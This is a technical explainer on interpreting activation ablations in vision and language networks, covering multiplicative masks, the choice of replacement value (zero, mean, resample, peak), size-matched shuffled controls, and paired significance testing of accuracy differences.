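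Biases break this rule because they don't shrink with the activations. With a bias of 1.5 for class B, the unedited network predicts A by 6 to 5.5, but halving all the activations gives B by 3.5 to 3. AlexNet and VGG11 have biases throughout. ResNet18 has batch normalisation after its convolutions, which has much the same effect because it subtracts and adds fixed numbers in evaluation mode. Skip connections can also break the rule, because an edit inside a block scales only one of the two branches that the block adds together.

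Multiplying a zero activation leaves it at zero. ReLU sets many activations to zero, and Kharyuk and colleagues placed their convolutional checkpoints after it, so a mask usually selects more activations than it changes. In the worked example, position 5 has a moderately high score of 0.5, but its activation is zero, so no gain can raise it, although adding a number could. Different activations are zero in different images, so a fixed mask also changes different activations in each image.

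### Gain, damping and the gradient

The difference between an edited and an unedited activation is

m × a − a = (m − 1) × a

The selected activations change by −0.5*a* when α = 0.5 and by +0.5*a* when α = 1.5. Comparing the two therefore shows the effect of direction, with the positions and the size of the change held constant. Setting α to 0 makes a change twice as large. Applying the 0.5 and 1.5 edits in succession doesn't restore the original activations, since 0.5 × 1.5 is 0.75.

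Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*, used the same arithmetic to change which word a language model predicts next. They multiplied activations by 1 + β*k*, where *k* is a learned number, so reversing the sign of β reverses the edit. If *k* is 0.5, a β of −1 multiplies the activation by 0.5 and a β of +1 multiplies it by 1.5. They trained the *k* values so that a positive β favoured the correct word and a negative β favoured a wrong one, with a separate term in the training objective for each direction.

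Each of their multipliers scales a whole vector of activations (1,600 numbers in the largest model they describe), so the ratios between those numbers stay the same. A sensitivity mask changes the ratios because it gives neighbouring positions different multipliers. The thresholded mask also never reverses an activation's sign, because α is never negative, while 1 + βk can be.

The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the class score changes as the activation increases. For a small edit, this gives the first-order approximation

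change in class score ≈ (α − 1) × sum of (activation × gradient) over the selected positions

In the worked example, the gradient of A's score is 1 at positions 1 and 2 and 0 elsewhere. The sum is 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 6, so the approximation predicts changes of −6, −3 and +3 for the three values of α. These match the table exactly because the class scores are plain sums of activations. The approximation also agrees with the rule for uniform scaling. In a ReLU network without biases, the sum over all positions equals the class score, so every class score is multiplied by α.

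Whether the prediction changes depends on the margin, which is A's score minus B's. The unedited margin is 2, and with the mask it becomes

2 + 6 × (α − 1) = 6α − 4

The margin reaches zero at α = 2/3. Reducing the two activations by a quarter would leave the prediction at A, but halving them changes it to B. No gain can change the prediction, because the margin grows with α. The two edits shift the margin by −3 and +3, but only damping affects accuracy for this image, so equal and opposite changes in activation needn't produce equal and opposite changes in accuracy. For an image that the network gets wrong, a gain could move the correct class into first place.

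The approximation fails when an edit switches a later unit on or off. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(a − 3) and *a* is 4. The unit's output and its gradient with respect to *a* are both 1.

| α | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| 1.5 | +2 | +2 |

The output can't fall below zero, so further damping has no effect once *a* drops to 3, at α = 0.75. Halving the activation therefore has the same effect on this unit as removing it, and raising it by half has twice the effect of halving it.

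The gradient can also miss an effect altogether. If *a* is 2.5, the later unit is off and its gradient is zero, so the approximation predicts no change for any α. But a gain of 1.5 raises *a* to 3.75 and the unit's output to 0.75. A gain leaves zero activations at the checkpoint unchanged, but it can switch on units in later layers. Max pooling causes similar jumps when an edit changes which activation in a block is the largest.

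The approximation is exact as long as no ReLU or max pooling step switches, because the rest of the network up to the class scores is then linear. Editing thousands of positions is likely to cause many switches, and a larger change to the same positions will generally cause more, so the approximation should be least reliable for α = 0. Editing several checkpoints at once adds another error because the multipliers compound. A signal that passes through selected positions at two checkpoints is scaled by 0.25 for α = 0.5 and by 2.25 for α = 1.5, whereas adding the separate first-order effects gives 0 and 2.

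The same approximation applies to the raw and inverted masks, with a separate (m − 1) for each position. For the inverted mask this factor is −s, so small scores make a small edit, and the gradient should give a reasonable estimate of its effect. For the raw mask the factor is s − 1, which is close to −1 when scores are small. The mask then removes nearly all of the activations, and the gradient at the unedited activations may give a poor estimate of the effect.

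## Choosing where to edit and what value to put in

The mask formulas don't specify where in the computation to multiply. Multiplying before rather than after a batch normalisation layer or a skip connection can change the result. The experimenter also has to choose a replacement value for the activation, because setting it to zero (α = 0) is only one way to remove its influence.

### Before or after ReLU, pooling and batch normalisation

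A mask has the same effect just before ReLU as just after it, because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) whenever c is not negative. Replacing activations with their mean can give different results in the two places. Suppose a unit's value before ReLU is −4 for half of the images and 6 for the other half. If the replacement happens before ReLU, the next layer receives the mean of −4 and 6, which is 1. If it happens after ReLU, the next layer receives the mean of 0 and 6, which is 3. Sensitivity scores also differ between the two places, because ReLU discards all variation among negative values.

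With max pooling, it also matters whether masking comes before or after pooling. If a block contains the values 5 and 4 and the mask halves the 5 before pooling, the block outputs 4, which is now the largest value. Halving the output after pooling gives 2.5.

Batch normalisation in evaluation mode computes

y = γ × (x − x̄) / s + β

where x̄ and *s* are the average and standard deviation of *x* recorded during training, and γ and β are learned numbers. Multiplying *x* by α before this step gives

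new y = α × y + (1 − α) × (β − γ × x̄ / s)

so setting *x* to zero doesn't make *y* zero. It makes *y* equal to the constant β − γx̄/s. If x̄ is −2, *s* and γ are 1 and β is 0, the channel's average output is 0, but zeroing its input raises the output to 2 for every image. An edit meant to silence the channel switches it on. In ResNet18, the checkpoints all come after batch normalisation.

### Before or after the skip addition

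A typical block in ResNet18 computes

output = ReLU(x + F(x))

where *x* is the block's input and F(x) is what its layers compute from it. Zeroing F(x) leaves *x* unchanged, because *x* comes out of an earlier ReLU and can't be negative. The resulting drop in accuracy measures what the block adds. Zeroing the sum removes *x* as well, so the drop measures how much the network needs everything that the earlier blocks have passed on at that position. If *x* is 5 and F(x) is 1, halving F(x) gives 5.5 and halving the sum gives 3.

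Kharyuk and colleagues name three of their ResNet18 checkpoints layer1, layer2 and layer3. In PyTorch's implementation, these are groups of blocks whose outputs come after the skip addition and the final ReLU. Masks at these checkpoints act on the sum, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to that group's filters alone.

### One checkpoint or several

Kharyuk and colleagues call a checkpoint convolutional if the last linear operation before it is a convolution. Each network has five such checkpoints, including those after pooling. They describe multiplying the highest-scoring activations "per checkpoint", which suggests that they masked activations at all five in the same forward pass, although they don't say so.

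If they did, a signal that passes through selected positions at every checkpoint is multiplied by 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, for α = 0.5 and by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, for α = 1.5. A single accuracy figure then can't show which checkpoint caused the damage. Early checkpoints may account for most of it, since ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in later ones in all three networks that Morcos and colleagues tested. The scores also describe the unedited network, so once the first mask has changed the activations, the positions selected at later checkpoints may no longer be the most sensitive. Running each of the five masks alone as well as together would show how much of the damage comes from their combination.

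Masking only one checkpoint lets later layers compensate using the unedited activations. Masking the same kind of unit at every checkpoint makes this harder, so it tests whether the network can work without such units at any stage.

Kharyuk and colleagues didn't mask the class scores, where a mask would change the prediction directly. Halving the score for "screen" would make the network choose "monitor" more often, regardless of the image or how well the earlier layers process it. Class scores can also be negative, so zeroing a score of −3 raises it and favors that class. The researchers also excluded the other fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG11, without giving a separate reason, so the masking experiments don't test the 8,192 activations those layers contain in each network.

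### Six replacement values

Let a(x) be the activation at one position for image *x*, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over a set of reference images. An ablation replaces a(x) with one of these values:

zero: 0

mean: μ

noise: μ + σ × ε, where ε is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1

resample: a(x′), where x′ is another image chosen at random

peak: the most common value of *a*

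optimal: the constant *c* that gives the lowest average loss

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares optimal ablation with zero, mean and resample ablation. Optimal ablation replaces activations with the constant *c* that minimises loss, the measure of error used in training. Zero and the mean are also constants, so neither can give a lower loss than *c* on the images used to find *c*. Optimal ablation therefore measures the least damage that any constant can do, but it requires an optimisation for each set of units.

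The simpler replacements are easy to write in a PyTorch hook:

```python
zero = torch.zeros_like(output)
mean = mu.expand_as(output)
noise = mu + sigma * torch.randn_like(output)
resample = output[torch.randperm(len(output))]   # other images in the batch

edited = torch.where(selected, replacement, output)
```

An activation consists of its average and its variation around that average:

a(x) = μ + (a(x) − μ)

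Zeroing removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the second, which is the part that carries information about the image. The methods also change the activation by different amounts:

| Edit | Average afterwards | Variance afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (α = 0) | 0 | 0 | μ² + σ² |
| Mean | μ | 0 | σ² |
| Noise or resample | μ | σ² | 2σ² |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5μ | 0.25σ² | 0.25(μ² + σ²) |
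| α = 1.5 | 1.5μ | 2.25σ² | 0.25(μ² + σ²) |

Suppose an activation *a* is 9 for half of the images and 11 for the rest, so μ is 10 and σ is 1. The mean squared change is 1 for mean ablation, 2 for resampling and 101 for zeroing. Now suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(*a* + *b* − 10), where *b* is another activation that varies between 0 and 4. With *a* at its mean of 10, the unit outputs *b*. With *a* at zero, the unit's input is never above −6, so it always outputs zero and the network loses the information in *b*, although the experimenter edited only *a*.

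This happens because zero is far outside *a*'s normal range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes the same risk in transformers, where every component adds its output to a shared stream that later components take as input. Zeroing an irrelevant component can push relevant ones out of their usual range. A reduced model had to keep more components to perform well with zero ablation than with mean ablation.

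### Register tokens in vision transformers

Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found a large difference between zeroing and the alternatives. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a token, which is a list of numbers (384 in the smaller models tested). An extra token, [CLS], collects information about the whole image. Register tokens are also extra tokens with no location in the image, and they take over global computation that would otherwise occupy some of the patch tokens.

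The experiment used DINOv2 with registers and DINOv3, which have four register tokens each. After every block of layers, hooks replaced these tokens with zeros, their average over 5,000 images, noise with the same mean and variance, or the registers of other images in the batch. Parodi and colleagues then measured how well the models classified images, matched patches between two images (correspondence) and labelled each patch with an object (segmentation). The last column shows how similar the patch tokens were to the unedited ones, where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

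| Registers replaced with | DINOv2 classification | DINOv3 classification | DINOv3 correspondence | DINOv3 segmentation | DINOv3 patch similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unedited) | 67.3% | 62.0% | 78.9% | 78.5% | 1.000 |
| Zeros | 48.4% | 25.4% | 57.8% | 47.6% | 0.584 |
| Mean | 67.0% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% | 0.999 |
| Noise | 67.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% | 78.6% | 0.998 |
| Other images' registers | 67.8% | 62.0% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 0.998 |

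Zeroing lowered DINOv3's classification accuracy by 36.6 percentage points, while every other replacement kept performance within about one point of the unedited network's on all three tasks. A larger version of DINOv3 showed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 73.3% to 36.8% with zeros but reaching 73.4% with each of the other replacements. The mean didn't need to be precise, since averaging over 100 images instead of 5,000 changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points.

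The damage depends on which tokens are zeroed. Zeroing four random patch tokens lowered scores by at most 1 point in the smaller models and 2.3 points in the larger ones. Zeroing the registers caused a disturbance that grew from layer to layer. By the last layer of the smaller DINOv3, it had changed the attention pattern (how strongly tokens draw on one another) about 177 times as much as mean replacement had.

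Parodi and colleagues conclude that these tasks require plausible values in the registers, but not image-specific ones. The evidence is somewhat stronger for DINOv2, where the replacements lowered patch similarity to between 0.95 and 0.96. In DINOv3 they barely changed the patches, so the test was weaker. The registers are still necessary, because the network needs something close to their average. Zeroing measures the network's combined reliance on that average and on the image-specific part.

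Replacing the [CLS] token with zeros or with its mean reduced classification accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance level, so mean replacement is not harmless for every token. But if the classifier uses only the [CLS] token, as this result suggests, the drop was inevitable, because the hooks also overwrote the token after the last block and so gave the classifier the same input for every image.

### When the mean does more damage than zero

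Morcos and colleagues found the opposite in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. They removed more and more channels, replacing each channel's activations with either zeros or their mean at each position. Zeroing was significantly less damaging, so they used it in all their other experiments. They also warned that setting a unit to a very unlikely value would probably harm performance drastically.

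A likely reason is that their networks use ReLU, which makes zero a common value. An activation that is 0 for 90% of images and 10 for the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes.

| Replacement | Change in 90% of images | Change in 10% of images | Average absolute change | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 |
| Mean | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 |

Mean ablation has the smaller average squared change, because the mean is the constant that minimizes it, but it alters the activation in every image, while zeroing has no effect on the nine images in ten where the activation is already zero. Averaging a whole channel across images also produces a faint blur of all the places where the feature has occurred, which may not resemble the channel's response to any real photograph.

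This explanation is plausible but untested. Mean ablation keeps the next layer's average input unchanged, which should help, especially because batch normalisation subtracts a fixed average in evaluation mode. One could test the explanation by comparing the two methods separately on channels that are often zero and on channels that rarely are.

A language-model study looks like a second case of the same effect. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, ablated the 1% of units that responded most to a grammatical rule and compared them with a random 1%:

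| Replacement | Drop, selected units | Drop, random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The drops are in percentage points of accuracy, averaged over seven models. Replacing random units with a mean lowered accuracy over three times as much as zeroing them, which makes the selected units look less special. But Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe the mean as an average over all units in all layers, not each unit's own average, so it may be an unusual value for many units. The mean was close to zero in five of the models, so most of the difference probably comes from the other two, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

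The replacement value sometimes matters much less. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) repeated their ablations of language models, setting activations to their means instead of to zero. The accuracy drops from the two methods correlated at 0.97 for attention heads and MLP blocks (small stacks of fully connected layers), and at 0.80 to 0.86 for individual neurons.

In 2024, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed peak ablation as a way to choose the least disruptive constant. They sort a neuron's activations into narrow bins and use the centre of the fullest bin. In the ReLU example this would be about 0, and in the register models it would probably be nearer the mean. They tested it on a vision transformer with a top-1 accuracy of 80.3%, ablating random attention neurons and using 1,000 ImageNet images:

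| Replacement | Top-1, half of the neurons ablated | Top-1, 90% ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | 47.7% | 0.2% |
| Mean | 48.7% | 0.2% |
| Zero | 48.7% | 0.5% |
| Resample (random pixels) | 39.3% | 0.4% |

Replacing activations with their mean, the peak of their distribution or zero worked about equally well, because most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero, so the three constants nearly coincide. With 90% of the neurons ablated, accuracy was too low to compare the methods. With half ablated, peak ablation did slightly better than the other methods in all three language models. In Mistral, accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation and to 48.0% with zero ablation.

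Pochinkov and colleagues found that resampling was the worst method for attention neurons in a vision transformer, but they took the replacement activations from images of random pixels. Parodi and colleagues took them from other photographs and found resampling harmless for registers. Random pixels may produce activations that no photograph does, so resampling keeps activations in their normal range only if the source images are normal too. Attention neurons may also carry much more image-specific information than registers.

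### Consequences for α = 0, 0.5 and 1.5

Setting α to 0 zero-ablates the selected positions. After ReLU, any position can be zero, so this should be less disruptive than zeroing registers. How often zeros occur depends on the checkpoint. All five convolutional checkpoints in VGG11 follow a pooling step that keeps the largest of four activations, so the result is zero only if all four are zero. If 70% of activations were zero independently, only 24% would be zero after pooling. Neighbouring activations tend to be zero together, so the true share is probably higher. The last convolutional checkpoint in ResNet18 averages 49 positions per channel, so a value there is zero only if all 49 are zero.

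A combination of zeros may be rare even where single zeros are common. With q = 0.5, the mask always zeroes the same half of the positions at a checkpoint, a pattern that probably no photograph would produce.

An experimenter can separate the two parts of the activation by scaling only the variation:

edited a = μ + α × (a − μ)

With α = 0, this formula is mean ablation. With α = 0.5, μ = 10 and an activation of 11, it gives 10.5, while the thresholded mask gives 5.5. If accuracy falls under the thresholded mask but not under this formula, the network relied on the average level of the selected activations, not on how they vary between images. With α = 1.5, the formula returns a negative number for any activation below a third of its mean. ReLU never outputs negative values, so the result needs a floor at zero.

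Multiplying an activation by α = 0.5 or α = 1.5 doesn't delete any information, because dividing by α restores the original value. Only α = 0 removes it. If accuracy drops at 0.5 or 1.5, the later layers can't use the information as well at its new strength, because training fitted their weights to the original values. After ReLU, halving an activation always gives a value between zero and the original, but multiplying by 1.5 can give a value larger than any the network produces on its own. If a position normally ranges from 0 to 12, for example, an α of 1.5 pushes every activation above 8 past the maximum.

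Scaling units up or down doesn't reliably reduce accuracy. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, scaled a group of attention heads in a language model for mathematics. Multiplying them by 1.3 raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 60, and halving them instead raised it to 63. Halving also raised the score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from 38.5 to 42.1, but lowered it on the harder AIME'24 from 13.3 to 3.3. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so the model went from four correct answers to one. If the MATH gains aren't just noise, strengthening and weakening the same units can both improve a score, so an increase in accuracy under α = 0.5 wouldn't by itself show that the selected units had been reducing accuracy.

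## Separating what was removed from the size of the disturbance

An edit can lower accuracy because the network lost something that the edited units computed, or because any change of that size at that place disrupts the later layers. In DINOv3, for example, zeroing the register tokens did great damage, but swapping in another image's registers did almost none, so the damage didn't come from losing information about the image.

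Accuracy may drop after an edit because the network needed what the units computed, or because the edit changed the activations by a large amount. A size-matched control can help separate these explanations. It makes a change of the same magnitude at the same place, but one unrelated to what the units compute. If the control lowers accuracy as much as the real edit does, the drop is poor evidence that the network needed what those units computed.

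### Shuffling the change

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) built such controls for an image classifier with two types of blocks. Some blocks use Mamba mixers, which scan the image patches in sequence, and others use attention mixers, which let patches draw directly on one another. Each block adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, much like a skip connection in ResNet18.

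They used mean ablation, with x̄ as the average of each channel of a block's output *x* over 256 reference images. This adds a perturbation to the residual stream:

Δ = x̄ − x

The shuffled control adds the same numbers to different channels, using a random order for each block that stays the same for all images and patches. The sign-flip control keeps each number in its own channel but reverses the sign in about half of the channels. Both controls preserve the size of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values.

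Suppose a block has four channels, and the correct class leads its closest rival by the sum of channels 1 and 2. The three edits then have these effects:

| Edit | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Size | Change in lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real ablation | −3 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 3.32 | −4 |
| Shuffled | +1 | 0 | −3 | −1 | 3.32 | +1 |
| Signs flipped in channels 2 and 4 | −3 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 3.32 | −2 |

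Only the real ablation removes all the support for the correct class. The sign-flip control still does half the damage because it leaves channel 1 in the same state as the real ablation does. Kousar and Zia therefore consider it the weaker control and use it to check the shuffled one. The drawback of shuffling is that it can put large values into channels that normally have small ones.

They define the content effect of a block as

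C = accuracy with the control − accuracy with the real ablation

in percentage points, averaged over ten random shuffles. If C is positive, the real ablation does more damage than the control. If C is near zero, the size and place of the change are enough to explain the damage.

### Results in MambaVision, Swin-T and DeiT-Small

Kousar and Zia ran the experiment on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B). For comparison, they also tested two attention-only transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. Swin-T lowers the resolution in stages, as MambaVision does, while DeiT-Small keeps it constant. The second column shows the average drop in top-1 accuracy from ablating a single block, and the next three show content effects, all in percentage points.

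| Network | Average drop | Average C | Highest C | Lowest C | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.02 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.01 | +0.25 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.04 | +0.13 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.07 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.11 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the controls did almost exactly as much damage as the ablations. The average content effect over its 12 blocks had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. L3B3 was the only block where the ablation did significantly more damage than the control. Ablating it lowered accuracy by 0.23 points, compared with 0.04 for the control.

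The two transformers show that the test can detect content effects. Ablating DeiT-Small's second layer lowered accuracy by 9.66 points and the shuffled control lowered it by 5.44, so 4.22 points of the damage depended on what the layer computed. The largest effect, in the first layer, had the opposite sign, with the real ablation lowering accuracy by only 1.36 points and the control by 10.11. This content effect of −8.75 points means that the direction of the change matters a great deal, but not that the network depends heavily on that layer. The control may have been so harmful because it moved large values into channels whose values are normally small.

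Positive and negative effects also cancel in an average, so an average near zero doesn't show that every block's effect is near zero. Swin-T's average content effect was only 0.07 points, although eight of its 12 blocks had significant effects.

MambaVision's small content effects partly reflect how little damage its blocks do. A block that costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated a content share, which divides the typical size of the content effects by the typical size of the damage:

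R = √[ sum of max(C² − v, 0) / sum of d² ]

Here *d* is the drop caused by ablating a block, *v* is the sampling variance of its C, and both sums run over the network's blocks. By this measure, MambaVision-T (0.20) is similar to Swin-T (0.24). MambaVision stands out for losing little accuracy when any single block is removed, not for having blocks with unusually little content.

Because C is squared, harm from the real ablation and harm from the control count equally toward R. DeiT-Small's high share of 0.91 comes largely from its first layer, where the control did more harm than the real ablation. Without that layer, the published figures give a share of about 0.46.

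### Block L2B4

Ablating L2B4 causes the largest drop of any single block in MambaVision-T, so an ordinary ablation study would rank it as the most important. Kousar and Zia use this block to illustrate a checklist for interpreting ablations.

They first recorded how they had computed the averages, and checked that leaving out the reference images changed no effect by more than 0.024 points. Ablating L2B4 lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, far too much to be chance, but the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29 points and the sign-flip control by 1.35. The content effects were −0.16 and −0.21, and neither remained significant after correcting for testing 12 blocks.

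The size and position of the perturbation explain most of L2B4's rank. Removing the block changes the residual stream by 30% of its size, more than removing any other block. Among the attention mixers, damage from the controls rose almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, by 5.4 points per unit of relative size. Position also matters, since perturbations of about 19% lowered accuracy by 0.58 points at L2B5, an attention mixer, but by only 0.08 points at L2B1, a Mamba mixer. Kousar and Zia can't tell whether this difference comes from the type of block or its depth, because the Mamba mixers always come first within a stage.

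L2B4 might still compute something that the other blocks can replace. When Kousar and Zia removed all six attention mixers together, the damage far exceeded that of the controls, so testing one block alone doesn't establish whether the network uses it.

The result also depends on the test images. Adding Gaussian noise to them raised the content effect of L2B0 from 0.08 to 4.07 points. An experimenter who tests masks on blurred or greyscale images therefore needs to run the controls on those images too.

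### Adapting the controls to masks

Kousar and Zia ablated whole blocks and did not test sensitivity masks. The following controls adapt their method to masks and are proposed experiments, not results.

The simplest control shuffles the sensitivity scores before building the mask. With *q* and α unchanged, the mask still selects the same number of positions and multiplies them by the same factor, but they are no longer the most sensitive ones. The experimenter can shuffle the scores in several ways, which answer different questions:

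| Control | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all positions | number of positions, α | choice of channels, location in the image, typical activation |
| Shuffle within each channel | number of positions in each channel, α | location in the image |
| Shuffle whole channels | number of positions, α, spatial patterns | link between each pattern and its filter |
| Random positions with matched size | size of the change, α | choice of positions, and usually their number |
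| Random damping or gain by channel | selected positions, size of each change | common direction of the changes |

A rolling mask has bars along the borders of the grid. If it does more damage than a mask shuffled over all positions, this may only mean that borders matter more than the centre. Shuffling whole channels of the mask keeps the bars but moves them to different filters, so it tests whether it matters which filters they belong to.

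In code, `selected` marks the positions above the quantile, and the masks multiply those positions by α:

```python
selected = score > cut
C, H, W = score.shape

all_positions = selected.flatten()[torch.randperm(C * H * W)].view(C, H, W)

order = torch.rand(C, H * W).argsort(dim=1)
within_channel = selected.flatten(1).gather(1, order).view(C, H, W)

whole_channels = selected[torch.randperm(C)]

sign = torch.randint(0, 2, (C, 1, 1)) * 2 - 1
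damp_or_gain = torch.where(selected, 1 + sign * (alpha - 1), 1.0)
```

The shuffle should leave out positions that are never active. Their scores are undefined, so the real mask never selects them, and editing them has no effect. A control that selected them would do too little damage.

Shuffled scores are also useful for raw masks, because they show how much of the damage comes from small scores alone. But if the real and shuffled masks both reduce accuracy to 0.1%, the measured content effect is zero only because accuracy can't fall any further, so the comparison needs a milder edit.

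### Matching the size of the change

Selecting the same number of positions doesn't guarantee a change of the same size. For one image, a thresholded mask changes the activations by

size = |α − 1| × √(sum of squared activations at the selected positions)

In the worked example for the masks, the activations are 4, 2, 1, 3 and 0. Halving the first two is a change of size 2.24 and makes the network predict B. Halving the first and third is a change of similar size, 2.06, but the network still predicts A, by 4 to 3.5. In this case, which activations the mask selects does matter.

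Experimenters often match random controls only on the number of units. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) reports that ablating 140 selected channels reduced an illusion-related difference in activation by 43.8%. In 500 ablations of 140 random channels, the average reduction was 4.7%, with 95% of results between −21.4% and 28.2%. The selected channels clearly differ from random ones, but the difference could be in the size of their activations as well as in what they represent.

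*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes a control that matches the size of the disturbance. It selects random features one at a time until removing them all would change the activations about as much as removing the features under study. For a mask, this means adding random positions until the average change over the test images is close to that of the real mask. This control usually masks a different number of positions, so it does not preserve *q*. To keep both *q* and the size of the disturbance approximately the same, the experimenter could group positions with similar average squared activation and shuffle only within each group.

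Matching is impossible if the selected units are much larger than all the others. In the small example, any fair control has to include position 1, because it contributes most of the size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes the same condition for single channels with extremely large activations, and reports that a seemingly special property of these channels was an effect of their magnitude.

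### Comparing α = 0.5 with α = 1.5

Multiplying activations by α = 0.5 or α = 1.5 changes them by equal amounts in opposite directions, so if damping lowers accuracy much more than gain does, the size of the change alone can't explain the difference. Similar drops are harder to interpret because both masks preserve the pattern of the selected units' activations. The later layers may depend on that pattern at its original strength, or they may be sensitive to any change in those units.

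To break the pattern, the experimenter can randomly choose a factor of 0.5 or 1.5 for each channel and multiply the activations at its selected positions by that factor. This is equivalent to the sign-flip control because both factors change an activation by the same amount, in opposite directions. Each channel gets a single factor so that neighbouring positions still change together, because opposite changes could cancel out in the next convolution. For α = 0, the opposite change is to multiply by 2, which may produce activations far above the normal range.

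### How many shuffles

A single shuffle can be misleading. In Swin-T's first block, Kousar and Zia found a content effect of 1.65 points with one shuffle but only 0.32 with ten. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares a learned change to a model's activations with random changes of the same size, using 20 random draws per control. It treats a result more extreme than nearly all of these draws as descriptive evidence, not as a calibrated significance test.

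If an experimenter ranks the real mask against *n* shuffled ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.09 for ten shuffles and 0.048 for twenty. Kousar and Zia avoided this limit by averaging accuracy over the shuffles and estimating the uncertainty from the images.

Ten controls for each of the 918 masks would take 9,180 runs per network. But for a given *q* and α, shuffling over all positions gives the same kind of random mask whichever augmentation the scores came from. The thresholded masks have only 15 combinations of *q* and α, so 150 runs would cover them all. Controls that preserve spatial patterns or match size need more runs because they are specific to each mask.

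### How precise an accuracy difference is

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, set out the statistics for comparing two versions of a model on the same test items. For an accuracy *p* measured on *N* images, the standard error is

√[ p × (1 − p) / N ]

At 70% accuracy on 50,000 images, the standard error of the accuracy is 0.205 percentage points. If the edited and unedited networks had classified separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.29 points, and a drop of less than 0.57 points could easily be due to chance.

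Both networks classify the same images, however, and agree on most of them. A paired comparison uses only the images on which they differ. If the edit turns *b* correct predictions into errors and corrects *c* errors, then

drop = (b − c) / N

standard error = √[ b + c − (b − c)² / N ] / N

For the earlier example of 900 losses and 400 gains, a drop of 1 percentage point, the paired standard error is 0.072 points, a quarter of the unpaired figure. The 95% interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.14 points. The comparison is more precise when an edit changes fewer predictions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the reduction in variance from pairing "free" because it needs no extra data.

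McNemar's test checks whether *b* and *c* differ by more than chance. If the edit has no effect on overall accuracy, each changed prediction is equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The exact version of the test calculates the probability, on that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

A bootstrap gives an interval for almost any comparison, including a content effect. The program draws 50,000 images at random from the test set with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each image's results for the real mask and all its controls together, then recalculates the content effect. Kousar and Zia repeated this procedure 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated effects form the interval.

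*Lost in the Request* (2026) warns that the bootstrap is unreliable when very few predictions change. Suppose a weak mask makes the classifier get five images wrong that it previously got right, and corrects none. McNemar's exact test gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, which isn't significant at the 5% level. But a bootstrap sample leaves out all five of these images only about 0.7% of the time, so the bootstrap gives a two-sided p = 0.013 and an interval that excludes zero.

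These intervals cover uncertainty about the images but not about training. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* that a larger test set reduces uncertainty about the images, but only training more copies of the network reduces uncertainty about training. A precise result for one copy of AlexNet may not hold for one trained from a different random start.

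### Testing hundreds of masks

If none of the 918 masks for a network had any effect, testing each at the 5% level would still make about 46 appear significant. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 918, or about 0.00005. This raises the smallest significant difference in the example with 1,300 changed predictions from 0.14 to 0.29 percentage points.

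Holm's method, which Kousar and Zia used across the blocks of each network, is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/918, the next with 0.05/917 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, explains that Holm's method gives every significant result that Bonferroni gives and sometimes more, with the same limit on the chance of any false positive.

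Many masks overlap. For the same scores, every position selected with q = 0.9 is also selected with q = 0.5, so the results from the two masks tend to be correlated. According to Hemerik, the Bonferroni correction is too conservative in such cases, and resampling methods can detect more real effects because they account for this correlation.

### Showing that a difference is small

A difference that isn't significant may be zero, or the experiment may be too imprecise to detect it. To show that the difference is small, the experimenter must choose a margin in advance and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies within it. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

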